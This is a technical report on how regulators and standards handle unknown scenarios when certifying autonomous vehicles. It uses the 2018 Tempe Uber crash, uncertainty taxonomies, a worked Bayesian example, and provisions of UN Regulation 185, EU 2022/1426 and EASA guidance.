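# Certifying autonomous systems for unknown scenarios: what test sets and uncertainty estimates can show

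## The problem of unknown scenarios and the three kinds of uncertainty

Certification is the decision, by a regulator or an assessor working for one, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a vehicle, aircraft or robot, that senses its surroundings and acts without a person directing each movement. Its certification depends largely on tests. The unit of testing is the scenario, a stretch of operation that includes the surroundings, the other actors and how they behave over time. For example, a van pulls out from the kerb on a wet street at dusk while a cyclist overtakes it. A test set is the collection of scenarios on which developers or assessors run the system and score the result.

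Developers state an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and traffic a system is intended for, and argue only that the system is safe within those limits. They present this argument as a safety case, a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence, that leads to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe for the stated use.

The weak point in certification is the unknown scenario, one that matters for safety but that the developers have not identified. It can lie well inside the operational design domain (ODD). A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is close to a textbook example, and it also shows that "unknown" is harder to define than it seems.

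### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe. An experimental automated driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail what the driving software could represent.

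The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, if it could not identify them, "other". It used the class to predict what each object would do. It gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated its position as fixed, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it might predict a crossing from the person's measured speed as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

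| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser ranging sensor) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
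| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected Herzberg at about 350 feet and kept tracking her until the crash. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history, so it treated a person walking steadily across a road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

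The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such cases because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

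The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The software was therefore not solely to blame, but its role is the most relevant to certification because a driverless car has no operator to fall back on.

The system logged no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the car was inside its ODD. Uber allowed testing in the Tempe area at any hour, at up to 45 mph, on pre-mapped urban and rural roads but not highways, and not in heavy rain or snow. None of these limits concerned how people behave. Uber's test record would also have reassured an assessor the day before the crash. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode,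 and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two, hitting a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other after the operator had swerved. An assessor reading that record would have worried about rear-end collisions.

Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training prepared them for it. People in the company therefore knew of the scenario, but the goals that the software could assign did not include it. This makes Tempe a borderline case of an unknown scenario, and it suggests that anyone who calls a scenario "unknown" needs to say who did not know of it or which model lacked it.

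After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to remove the one-second pause. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version would have classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber produced these figures itself, for the scenario it had most reason to fix. They are decent evidence that engineers can fix an omission after someone has identified it, but they give no information about omissions that nobody has identified yet.

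### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

Classical safety engineering for cars deals with parts that break. No part broke in Tempe, and engineers classify such cases under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes SOTIF as the field concerned with shortcomings in the intended function or its implementation. ISO 21448, the international standard for this field, sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis, sets out what developers should do with each group.

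| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Shrink this group by improving the system or restricting its use | Enlarge this group as far as possible |
| **Unknown** | Search for these scenarios, so that they become known | Harmless, though any search will turn up many of them |

A finished test set belongs in the top row because a tester has to describe a scenario to include it. The rows are less distinct than they look in the grid, though, because Adee counts three different things as unknown. Developers may have written down a condition, such as heavy rain, without knowing how the system responds to it. They may know two conditions separately but miss their combined effect, such as one car hiding another in dense traffic. Or nobody may have thought of a condition.

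Running the test set reveals the unknown responses. It can also catch combinations of conditions, but only those that testers think to include. A condition nobody has thought of will not be on any list compiled from what people already know. Random testing and ordinary road driving can expose the system to such a condition without anyone naming it first, and by Adee's account the standard recommends random testing for this purpose. In Tempe, the fleet's operators met midblock pedestrians while driving, but the software still made no provision for them. An encounter on the road helps only if the people who design the system learn of it and act on it.

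The bottom row also changes over time. Adee points out that e-scooters were not part of road traffic a decade ago, so a list that was complete then would be incomplete now. He also recalls that Volvo's self-driving cars failed to detect kangaroos in Australia, despite having a detection system for large animals, because kangaroos move irregularly. As in Tempe, the system had a broad class that should have covered the case, but movement caused the problem. A checklist of object types would have marked both cases as covered.

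### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

The four-way grid sorts scenarios but does not show what kind of ignorance lies behind a gap, which matters because different kinds need different remedies. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) observe that engineers use models of the world to develop systems, and they locate uncertainty in the relation between model and world. They explain this with a universe that contains only two planets.

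One can model the planets in this universe in two ways. Newton's laws give a deterministic model, in which the starting positions and velocities fix every later position. Alternatively, an observer can record the positions many times and estimate the probability of finding a planet in any given region of space. The planets are the same in both cases, so chance enters through the choice of the second model.

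Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains in a probabilistic model even when the probability distribution is known exactly. For example, if a model describes a planet's position only by a probability distribution, an observer cannot use that distribution alone to determine where the planet is now. More data cannot remove this uncertainty under that model.

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the model that the modeller is aware of. In the probabilistic model, it is the gap between the true probabilities and the observer's estimates from a finite number of sightings, and it shrinks with more sightings. In the deterministic model, it appears when the planets turn out to be lumpy bodies instead of ideal points. Newton's laws still hold, but a calculation with point masses is slightly off, and measuring how the mass is distributed would improve it.

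Ontological uncertainty arises when a model omits something relevant because the modeller is completely unaware of it. Suppose an observer has only ever seen two planets and therefore models their orbits as if no others exist. If there is a third planet, the orbits will start to deviate from the predictions. Measuring the two known planets more precisely will not correct the predictions. The observer has to suspect a third body and rebuild the model to include it.

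As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee treat epistemic uncertainty as a question of the model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty as a question of its correctness. They suggest surprise as a sign of ontological uncertainty, but admit that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred. They point to conditional entropy as a formal measure of surprise. It is roughly the information about the real system that someone who has the model still lacks. But computing it requires probabilities for the states of the real system, which are unavailable when the system includes a planet nobody suspects.

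The example of the lumpy planets raises a second difficulty. A point-mass model cannot represent an uneven distribution of mass, so one could equally call that gap ontological. Gansch and Adee call it epistemic because the modeller knows about the simplification. There are two tests here, whether the model represents the thing and whether the modeller is aware of it, and they give different results in Tempe. Uber's operators were aware of midblock crossings, but the software had no goal that represented them. For certification, the first test is more practical because an assessor can inspect a model but can hardly inspect what everyone in a company was aware of. By that test, ontological uncertainty is ignorance of things that exist and matter but that the model does not represent at all, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about quantities that it does represent.

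The Tempe case involves all three kinds of uncertainty. Whether somebody steps into the road on a given pass is aleatory. How often the lidar mistakes a person with a bicycle for a vehicle is epistemic, because more driving would have pinned the rate down. The system's failure to consider that a pedestrian might have the goal of crossing between junctions is ontological. Another 50,000 passes would not have revealed this missing goal unless someone had checked the recordings for it.

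Gansch and Adee describe four ways to deal with these uncertainties. Developers can prevent uncertainty by using simpler architectures or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). They can remove it through analysis before release and field observation afterwards. They can make the system tolerate it, with overlapping sensors or learned components that report their own epistemic uncertainty. They can also forecast how much remains. For ontological uncertainty, Gansch and Adee are sceptical of tolerance because developers can build only limited knowledge into a system, and they have more confidence in removal during use.

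### A worked example with an "unknown" state

Gansch and Adee build a small Bayesian network to show how a safety analysis might represent all three kinds of uncertainty at once. The network is a diagram of random variables connected by arrows, each with a table of conditional probabilities. One variable is the actual object, and the other is what a camera with an image classifier reports. The developers expect only cars and pedestrians but accept that other things may exist, so they add a state called "unknown". They assume that 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown. These shares represent the aleatory uncertainty. All the figures are illustrative.

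| Object really there | Output: car | Output: pedestrian | Car/pedestrian | Output: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian (0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The car/pedestrian column represents epistemic uncertainty in the network. It holds the share of probability that the analysts cannot divide between the two labels because they do not know the classifier's performance well enough. The classifier itself cannot output "car/pedestrian" as a result.

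Now suppose the output is "none". Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unknown object is present. First, the total probability of the output:

P(none) = 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.0135 + 0.07 = 0.1105

Then the share of it that comes from unknown objects:

P(unknown | none) = 0.07 / 0.1105 ≈ 0.63

In this toy world, when the report is "none", there is therefore about a 63% probability that something unforeseen is present. A planner that treated "none" as an empty road would make a serious mistake.

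Each row of the table lists conditional probabilities, so it should add up to 1. The first two rows do, but the row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9. This error has little effect on the result, which rises from 63% to 66% if the missing 0.1 belongs under "none" and stays at 63% if it belongs in any other column.

The prior matters far more. If the share of unknown objects is set at 1% instead of 10%, with cars and pedestrians in the same proportion, the same calculation gives 14%. At 0.1%, it gives 1.5%. The data do not show which of these figures is right, because the developers have not measured the share of objects that nobody has thought of.

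Of every ten unknown objects in the table, seven are classified as "none", two are in the undecided column, and one is missing because of the arithmetic slip. A real classifier has no undecided output, so it would label each of those two as a car or a pedestrian. With the worst split of the undecided column, and leaving aside the missing tenth, about 7% of "pedestrian" outputs would be unknown objects, with no warning to indicate this.

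The "unknown" state leaves room for surprises and keeps the analysis from assuming that every object is a car or a pedestrian. But once the state has a probability, part of the ontological question becomes epistemic, because the model now includes an estimate of how likely other objects are, which could be wrong and which field data could improve. Adee accepts this in his later thesis, where he writes that ontological uncertainty rests on expert guesses and that any algorithm that quantified it would make it epistemic. What remains ontological is whatever the new state does not cover. It covers unknown objects, but not a known object that behaves in an unforeseen way, which was the situation in Tempe. Uber's software had a similar state, the class "other", and assumed that any object in that class would stay where it was.

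### Other ways to divide uncertainty

The three-part scheme has competitors, and the oldest objection to it is that the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), an article on engineering risk, calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The label then describes a choice of model rather than a property of the road. For example, a team that records only pedestrians' positions would treat their next step as random, but could partly predict it by also recording which way they are looking.

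The two kinds also mix. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their knowledge of that randomness is imperfect. An assessor who sees uncertainty described as "aleatory" in a safety case has good reason to ask under which model it is aleatory, because the term also implies that collecting more data would not reduce it.

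This two-part view handles the third planet badly. A modeller who has never thought of the planet is unaware of the uncertainty and so sees no way to reduce it, which means the criterion cannot usefully classify it. Gansch and Adee add a separate category for a practical reason, that finding something missing takes different work from measuring something known. That seems sufficient, provided the category is understood to depend on the model.

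*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for people who build models to advise policymakers, takes the modeller's point of view and ranks uncertainty by depth, from statistical uncertainty through scenario uncertainty to outright ignorance. (A scenario here is a possible future, not a stretch of driving.) *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a post on a quality-management site that draws on Walker's work, describes four levels: a single prediction with some variation, several possibilities with a probability for each, a set of distinct futures with defined outcomes, and knowing only that something crucial is missing. When people disagree about the level, the post recommends assuming the deepest one anyone proposes until evidence persuades the proposer otherwise. In certification, this rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a shallower level. A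 developer who assigns a 10% probability to unknown objects has moved from the fourth level to the second and must justify the move. Taken literally, though, the rule would let one stubborn sceptic block any approval, so it needs a standard for what counts as enough evidence.

In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues classify uncertainty by the task it obstructs. Specification uncertainty is the difficulty of stating what safe behaviour would be in a complex environment. Technical uncertainty is the difficulty of making the system behave predictably under all operating conditions. Assurance uncertainty is the difficulty of arguing, with enough confidence, that the system has met its safety goals. The Tempe case includes an example of each: a design that never provided for people who cross midblock,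 a classification that changed from one moment to the next, and 50,000 passes that might have looked like proof of safety. The scheme is convenient for assigning work within a project, but the division into aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty is more useful to an assessor deciding whether more data would help.

The two groups also disagree about how well a system can handle ontological uncertainty, and an assessor will have to settle the question. Eilers and colleagues hold that an ensemble, several models trained for the same task whose disagreement serves as a warning, can satisfy an assurance argument even where ontological uncertainty is present. Gansch and Adee think that mechanisms inside the system can hardly cope with it.

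Anyone approving an autonomous system therefore needs answers to three questions. Can a test set cover the unknown scenarios that matter, or at least support an estimate of how much it has missed? Which kinds of ignorance make the members of an ensemble disagree, and which leave them confidently agreeing on a wrong answer? What further evidence should approval require, before release and in service, to address what neither tests nor ensemble disagreement can reveal?

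## What approval rules and standards ask about unknown scenarios

An assessor starts with the rules because they determine what an applicant must submit and what the assessor may request. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs type approval, which means an authority must approve a design before the manufacturer can sell vehicles built to it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead. Engineering standards are not legally binding by themselves, though regulators may treat them as good practice.

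The UN and European rules are based on what is foreseeable. They require the manufacturer to explain how it looked for scenarios, and they leave part of the remaining risk to monitoring after sale. No regulator requires a list of everything a vehicle could meet, because nobody could write one. A person crossing midblock in Tempe was foreseeable, because Uber's operators had already encountered people doing so. A rule based on foreseeability can therefore help identify situations that a company knows about but its software doesn't represent. It is much less useful for conditions that nobody has thought of.

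### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules cover only systems that perform the whole driving task within their ODD, which excludes driver assistance. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

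The forum voted twice, because two treaties with different members govern vehicle rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and backed the rules unanimously. That agreement lets manufacturers sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. In the other vote, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, chose to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for such mutual recognition.

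After the vote, Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, still has to go through an objection period before it can enter into force. The United Nations (2026) told the parties in a notice dated 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take at least 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. Any country can still decline to apply it. The regulation gives states a common basis for issuing their own approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it does not itself admit driverless cars to public roads.

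In March 2026, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, monitoring and reporting in service, and the safety management system (the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for finding and controlling risks). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the session report. Under this approach, the applicant has to argue that the system is safe, and the authority has to judge the argument.

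Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes enough of the paragraphs on testing for readers to check its interpretation. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has a commercial reason to read the requirements strictly. The applicant must describe how it identifies and generates nominal scenarios (ordinary driving), critical scenarios (prompt action is needed to avoid a crash or make it less severe) and failure scenarios (the system has a fault). The method must draw on recorded data, expert knowledge and random generation.

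Random generation is the part of this requirement that comes closest to unknown scenarios. A generator can produce a combination that no expert proposed and no car recorded, such as a cyclist hidden behind a reversing lorry in low sun. But it draws from variables that somebody programmed. If it moves pedestrians only along pavements and crosswalks, none of its scenarios will include a pedestrian crossing midblock, however many it generates.

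The applicant must then explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Assessors look at simulation, test-track and road results together, so evidence from one can fill a gap in another. According to an annex, manufacturers can measure coverage by the scenarios they include in the tests or by the driving skills the system demonstrated in them.

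None of the quoted paragraphs contains a percentage. The manufacturer picks the metric and the target, and the assessor decides whether the result is reasonable. Two manufacturers could both report 95% coverage after dividing the same roads into different lists of conditions. In Tempe, a coverage measure based only on Uber's stated limits would have left out pedestrian behavior.

Foretellix concludes from the text that insufficient coverage can cause an application to fail. This follows from a paragraph that requires reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions for a robust safety case. Foretellix also concludes that miles driven are not evidence, which goes too far because road driving is one of the three accepted sources of test evidence. However, total mileage does not show which conditions the car met.

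Assessors will rely on a guidance document to decide what "reasonable" means, and its drafting papers suggest that they will have wide discretion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's April 2026 proposal for explaining the paragraph on selecting scenarios. The proposed text encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and the total number. The Commission also removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. That is a real loss for assessors, because a statistical argument connects the number of tests run to a claim about situations outside them. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that the guidance's examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory and that each safety case needs to be assessed on its own merits.

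A more direct way to find scenarios a manufacturer has missed is to have someone else look for them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal by SAE, the engineering society known for its levels of driving automation. Under the proposal, an assessor could identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them under an agreed protocol. An assessor who has examined other companies' systems may well think of scenarios the manufacturer did not, though this does little to uncover those unknown to the whole industry.

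Under the Commission's proposal, an assessor runs confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may choose scenarios for these tests by consulting the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case, all of which the manufacturer writes. This is a weakness, because an assessor who used only these sources would miss whatever the manufacturer had overlooked. It would be better to also use scenarios from accident records or other fleets.

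The quoted paragraphs do not mention a driving system's estimates of its own uncertainty. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists papers that China submitted to the forum's group on artificial intelligence in March 2026, including one on uncertainty in object detection and one on measuring SOTIF risk while the car is driving, but such submissions are far from becoming requirements. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an "AI management system" that would regulate data, model development and operational monitoring through a company's processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and the need to re-approve model updates. An authority following the proposal would presumably audit how a company manages an uncertainty monitor, without setting a pass mark for the monitor itself.

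Work on amendments began before the regulation took effect. The United Kingdom submitted a paper in September 2026 that identifies requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions and engineers can see little of how it decides. Governments and companies responding to Japan generally considered the existing framework applicable to such systems, but GlobalAutoRegs lists "safety assurance and handling of unknown scenarios" among the consultation's topics. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, fairly describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

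### The European Union's binding rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force, is binding, and applies directly in every EU member state. It covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in automated valet parking. It requires manufacturers to pass certain listed scenarios where they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and to find and handle scenarios beyond the list.

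The listed scenarios come with precise conditions. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the automated car, the regulation sets a threshold for the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The figures it tabulates follow this formula:

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the car needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full force. If the automated car is 40 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, v is 11.1 m/s and the threshold is 11.1/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 1.18 seconds. The automated car must avoid the collision if the other vehicle leaves more time than that and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the other vehicle leaves less time, the system may aim to soften the impact only if the manufacturer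 can show that this is safer.

A rule can set exact limits only for a scenario that somebody has already described, and a similar crash can still fall outside them. In urban and rural driving, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. Uber's car was travelling at 39 mph (about 63 km/h) just before it hit Elaine Herzberg, so the crash would have fallen slightly outside this condition.

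The second duty is meant to cover such cases. Scenarios missing from the list "shall be generated to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and the manufacturer must document its method. The definition of critical scenarios includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". Together, these passages mean that the manufacturer cannot leave out an event that a competent engineer should anticipate just because it is very unlikely on any given trip.

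An appendix describes how to generate the scenarios. Engineers list the objects in the ODD, what each object might do, and how the system should respond. A table of examples includes a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, with the response "Yield, decelerate, stop". A developer who worked through that table would have noticed the omission in Uber's software. The table also includes animals moving into and out of the lane, but not the irregular movement that made Volvo's kangaroo detection fail.

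The manufacturer then gives each scenario concrete values, such as the pedestrian's speed, and must support them with evidence. For critical scenarios, these values "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". This sensible advice against trusting a finite sample has testers try, for example, a pedestrian faster than any on record. It addresses what the previous section called epistemic uncertainty. It does not add variables missing from the model, so it does not reduce ontological uncertainty.

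The regulation requires an applicant to report the "uncertainty of the results" of its verification and validation. This requirement covers the test evidence as a whole, not whether the car can detect its own uncertainty on the road. Two other provisions come closer to requiring this. The system must recognise when it reaches the limits of its ODD, and it must evaluate its own ability to perform the driving task. A developer could offer disagreement among an ensemble's models as part of the evidence that a system meets either requirement. But the regulation lists conditions such as rain, fog, light, lane markings and road type for the system to recognise, and it places the self-evaluation requirement under system failures. The Tempe crash involved neither a breached ODD limit nor a logged system failure.

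Each manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), and manufacturers may use other metrics if they can justify them. The benchmark is a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The authority checks the manufacturer's argument by examining a sample of the evidence through "targeted spot checks and tests".

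The first large change to the regulation came in March 2026 and concerned valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that approvals of driverless vehicles had until then relied on a small-series scheme with a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The amendment adds the technical requirements needed before the Commission lifts that limit for valet parking. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid colliding with anything that crosses or stands in its path. The manufacturer must also run additional scenarios within the ODD when the authority requests them, which helps the authority address omissions.

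Many of the tests in the same amendment use a "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. The basic tests therefore exclude, by definition, anyone too small for the system to detect, and an assessor has to notice this and ask for a smaller object.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep managing safety for as long as the system is available on the vehicle. The regulation requires the manufacturer's processes to address new traffic scenarios, among other things. The vehicle must record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a stop in a safe place. Most of these events depend on the system detecting a problem. If a car misread a situation with full confidence and missed a pedestrian by a few centimetres, it might record none of them.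 The regulation's definition of in-service monitoring also includes data from other sources, and a complaint or a roadside camera might reveal what the car did not record.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European framework leaves uncertainties unresolved at type approval and adjusts both the technology and the rules after vehicles reach the market. He identifies three changes in how regulators work: they narrow the problem using the operational design domain (ODD), test overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of single components, and rely on road tests and surveillance that make testing harder to distinguish from deployment. In his view, the public have become test subjects in a growing experiment.

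The regulation's wording supports much of this. A manufacturer that departs from the listed test parameters must justify its assumptions and support their validity with in-service monitoring data. For a new system, most of that evidence can exist only after release. But the authority does make a decision before then, since it must find the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service. Eriksson is right that approval does not resolve the uncertainty, but no test before release could resolve all of it. The regulation also does not require an applicant to estimate how much its scenario search has missed, which is a more practical complaint. An authority could ask for that estimate before approval and compare it with what the fleet then encounters.

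### Great Britain and the United States

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding law in Great Britain, but in 2026 the government was still working on the principles for applying it. It consulted on a draft statement of safety principles from 17 June to 9 September. The draft has no legal force, but the final statement will guide the Secretary of State in deciding whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely.

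The draft sets an outcome-based standard, under which an authorised vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The National Law Review's summary lists ten principles. The one most relevant to unknown scenarios requires a vehicle to stay under control "during unexpected events or rapidly changing conditions". Another requires it to recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. The summary includes no coverage measure or figure for uncertainty.

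A standard of this kind applies to every scenario, including those nobody has listed. A careful driver would have braked for Herzberg whether or not a regulation named midblock crossings. But an assessor cannot observe how a vehicle performs in an unlisted scenario before the vehicle meets it. The draft does address a related error, comparing the vehicle with the wrong drivers. It requires human data to come from comparable places and circumstances, and to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

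In the United States, no federal authority examines a design before sale, so manufacturers don't have to persuade a federal regulator in advance that their systems can handle unknown scenarios. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, offers voluntary guidance on automated driving and has begun to update it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year, with a possible extension. The proposed chapters include the safety case, safety management systems, and verification and validation. The United States voted for the global rules in Geneva, but the relevant agreement does not oblige it to accept approvals from other countries.

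### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

Standards treat unknown scenarios as a separate subject more than most of the laws do. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, the source of the four-way grid in the previous section, is a voluntary standard. Developers who follow it must argue that the unknown hazardous scenarios left after their search pose an acceptably low risk. The standard offers no guarantee that a search will ever be finished, so developers must justify when they stopped searching.

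UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls that a developer must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessor to check the argument. It does not set pass/fail criteria for how safely the product performs. It does call for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. These indicators help with unknown scenarios because they can reveal a problem before anyone knows what it is. If the safety case includes a claim that the car brakes hard once per thousand miles, and the fleet brakes hard five times as often, the developer has grounds to investigate even if no one has identified the scenario responsible.

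ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit the effects of errors, and the evidence for an assurance argument. A developer could include an ensemble among those design measures, but would still have to show that the ensemble produces warnings when the system is wrong.

ISO/TS 5083 is the newest of the group. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists it as current since 31 May 2025. According to BSI's scope text, it gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety through design, testing and work after deployment. It applies to level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and to level 4 systems, which need no human fallback within their ODD. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under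 development when it was published. An assessor reviewing a safety case that cites ISO/TS 5083 should therefore check when development began, because the developer of an older system may have followed only parts of the document.

### Aviation's demands on data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approaches unknown scenarios through the data used to train and test a learned component. The second issue of its guidance, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not aircraft that operate without human oversight. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes the evidence the agency expects from applicants.

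EASA asks the applicant to describe the component's ODD in measurable parameters, and then to show that the data are complete and representative. It considers data complete if they sufficiently cover the whole space of the ODD, and representative if their key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in operation. This report calls completeness in EASA's sense "coverage", because the applicant measures it against parameters it has chosen itself. A data set can be complete in this sense and still lack a relevant condition that nobody made into a parameter.

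The demands for complete and representative data can also conflict. For a camera system that finds the runway, a complete data set needs many night landings in heavy rain because the ODD includes them, while a representative one needs few because such landings are rare. An applicant can meet both demands by keeping separate data sets or by weighting the results, but an assessor has to know which set a reported score came from. A system can have a low error rate on representative data and still perform poorly in rare conditions, and its error rate on deliberately unusual data does not describe its performance in ordinary service.

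In November 2025, EASA took a first step towards turning the guidance into regulation by opening a consultation on proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A proposal under consultation creates no duties for applicants.

### Coverage percentages and disagreement scores

A coverage percentage is not enough for approval under any of these rules or standards. UN Regulation No. 185 comes closest because it requires a metric and a target, but its assessors judge tests by "coverage, consistency, and relevance" together, and coverage supports only one part of a safety case. A manufacturer that reaches 100% of its own list has shown that it did what it planned, but the assessor must still ask where the list came from.

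The rules give even less weight to disagreement among an ensemble's models. Neither the European provisions on scenarios and system performance nor the quoted UN provisions on coverage set a threshold for it. Developers may use it to support a claim that the system recognises its limits, but they must then prove that the system does so in the situations that matter.

| Instrument | Status | Unknown scenarios | Coverage and uncertainty | After approval |
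|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due in force January 2027; binding on states that apply it | Documented method for identifying and generating scenarios | "Reasonable coverage", with metric and target chosen by the manufacturer; no disagreement threshold in the quoted text | Monitoring and reporting |
| EU 2022/1426 | Binding; amended March 2026 | Duty to generate foreseeable critical scenarios beyond the list | No coverage percentage; applicant reports uncertainty of test results | Lifetime safety management and reporting |
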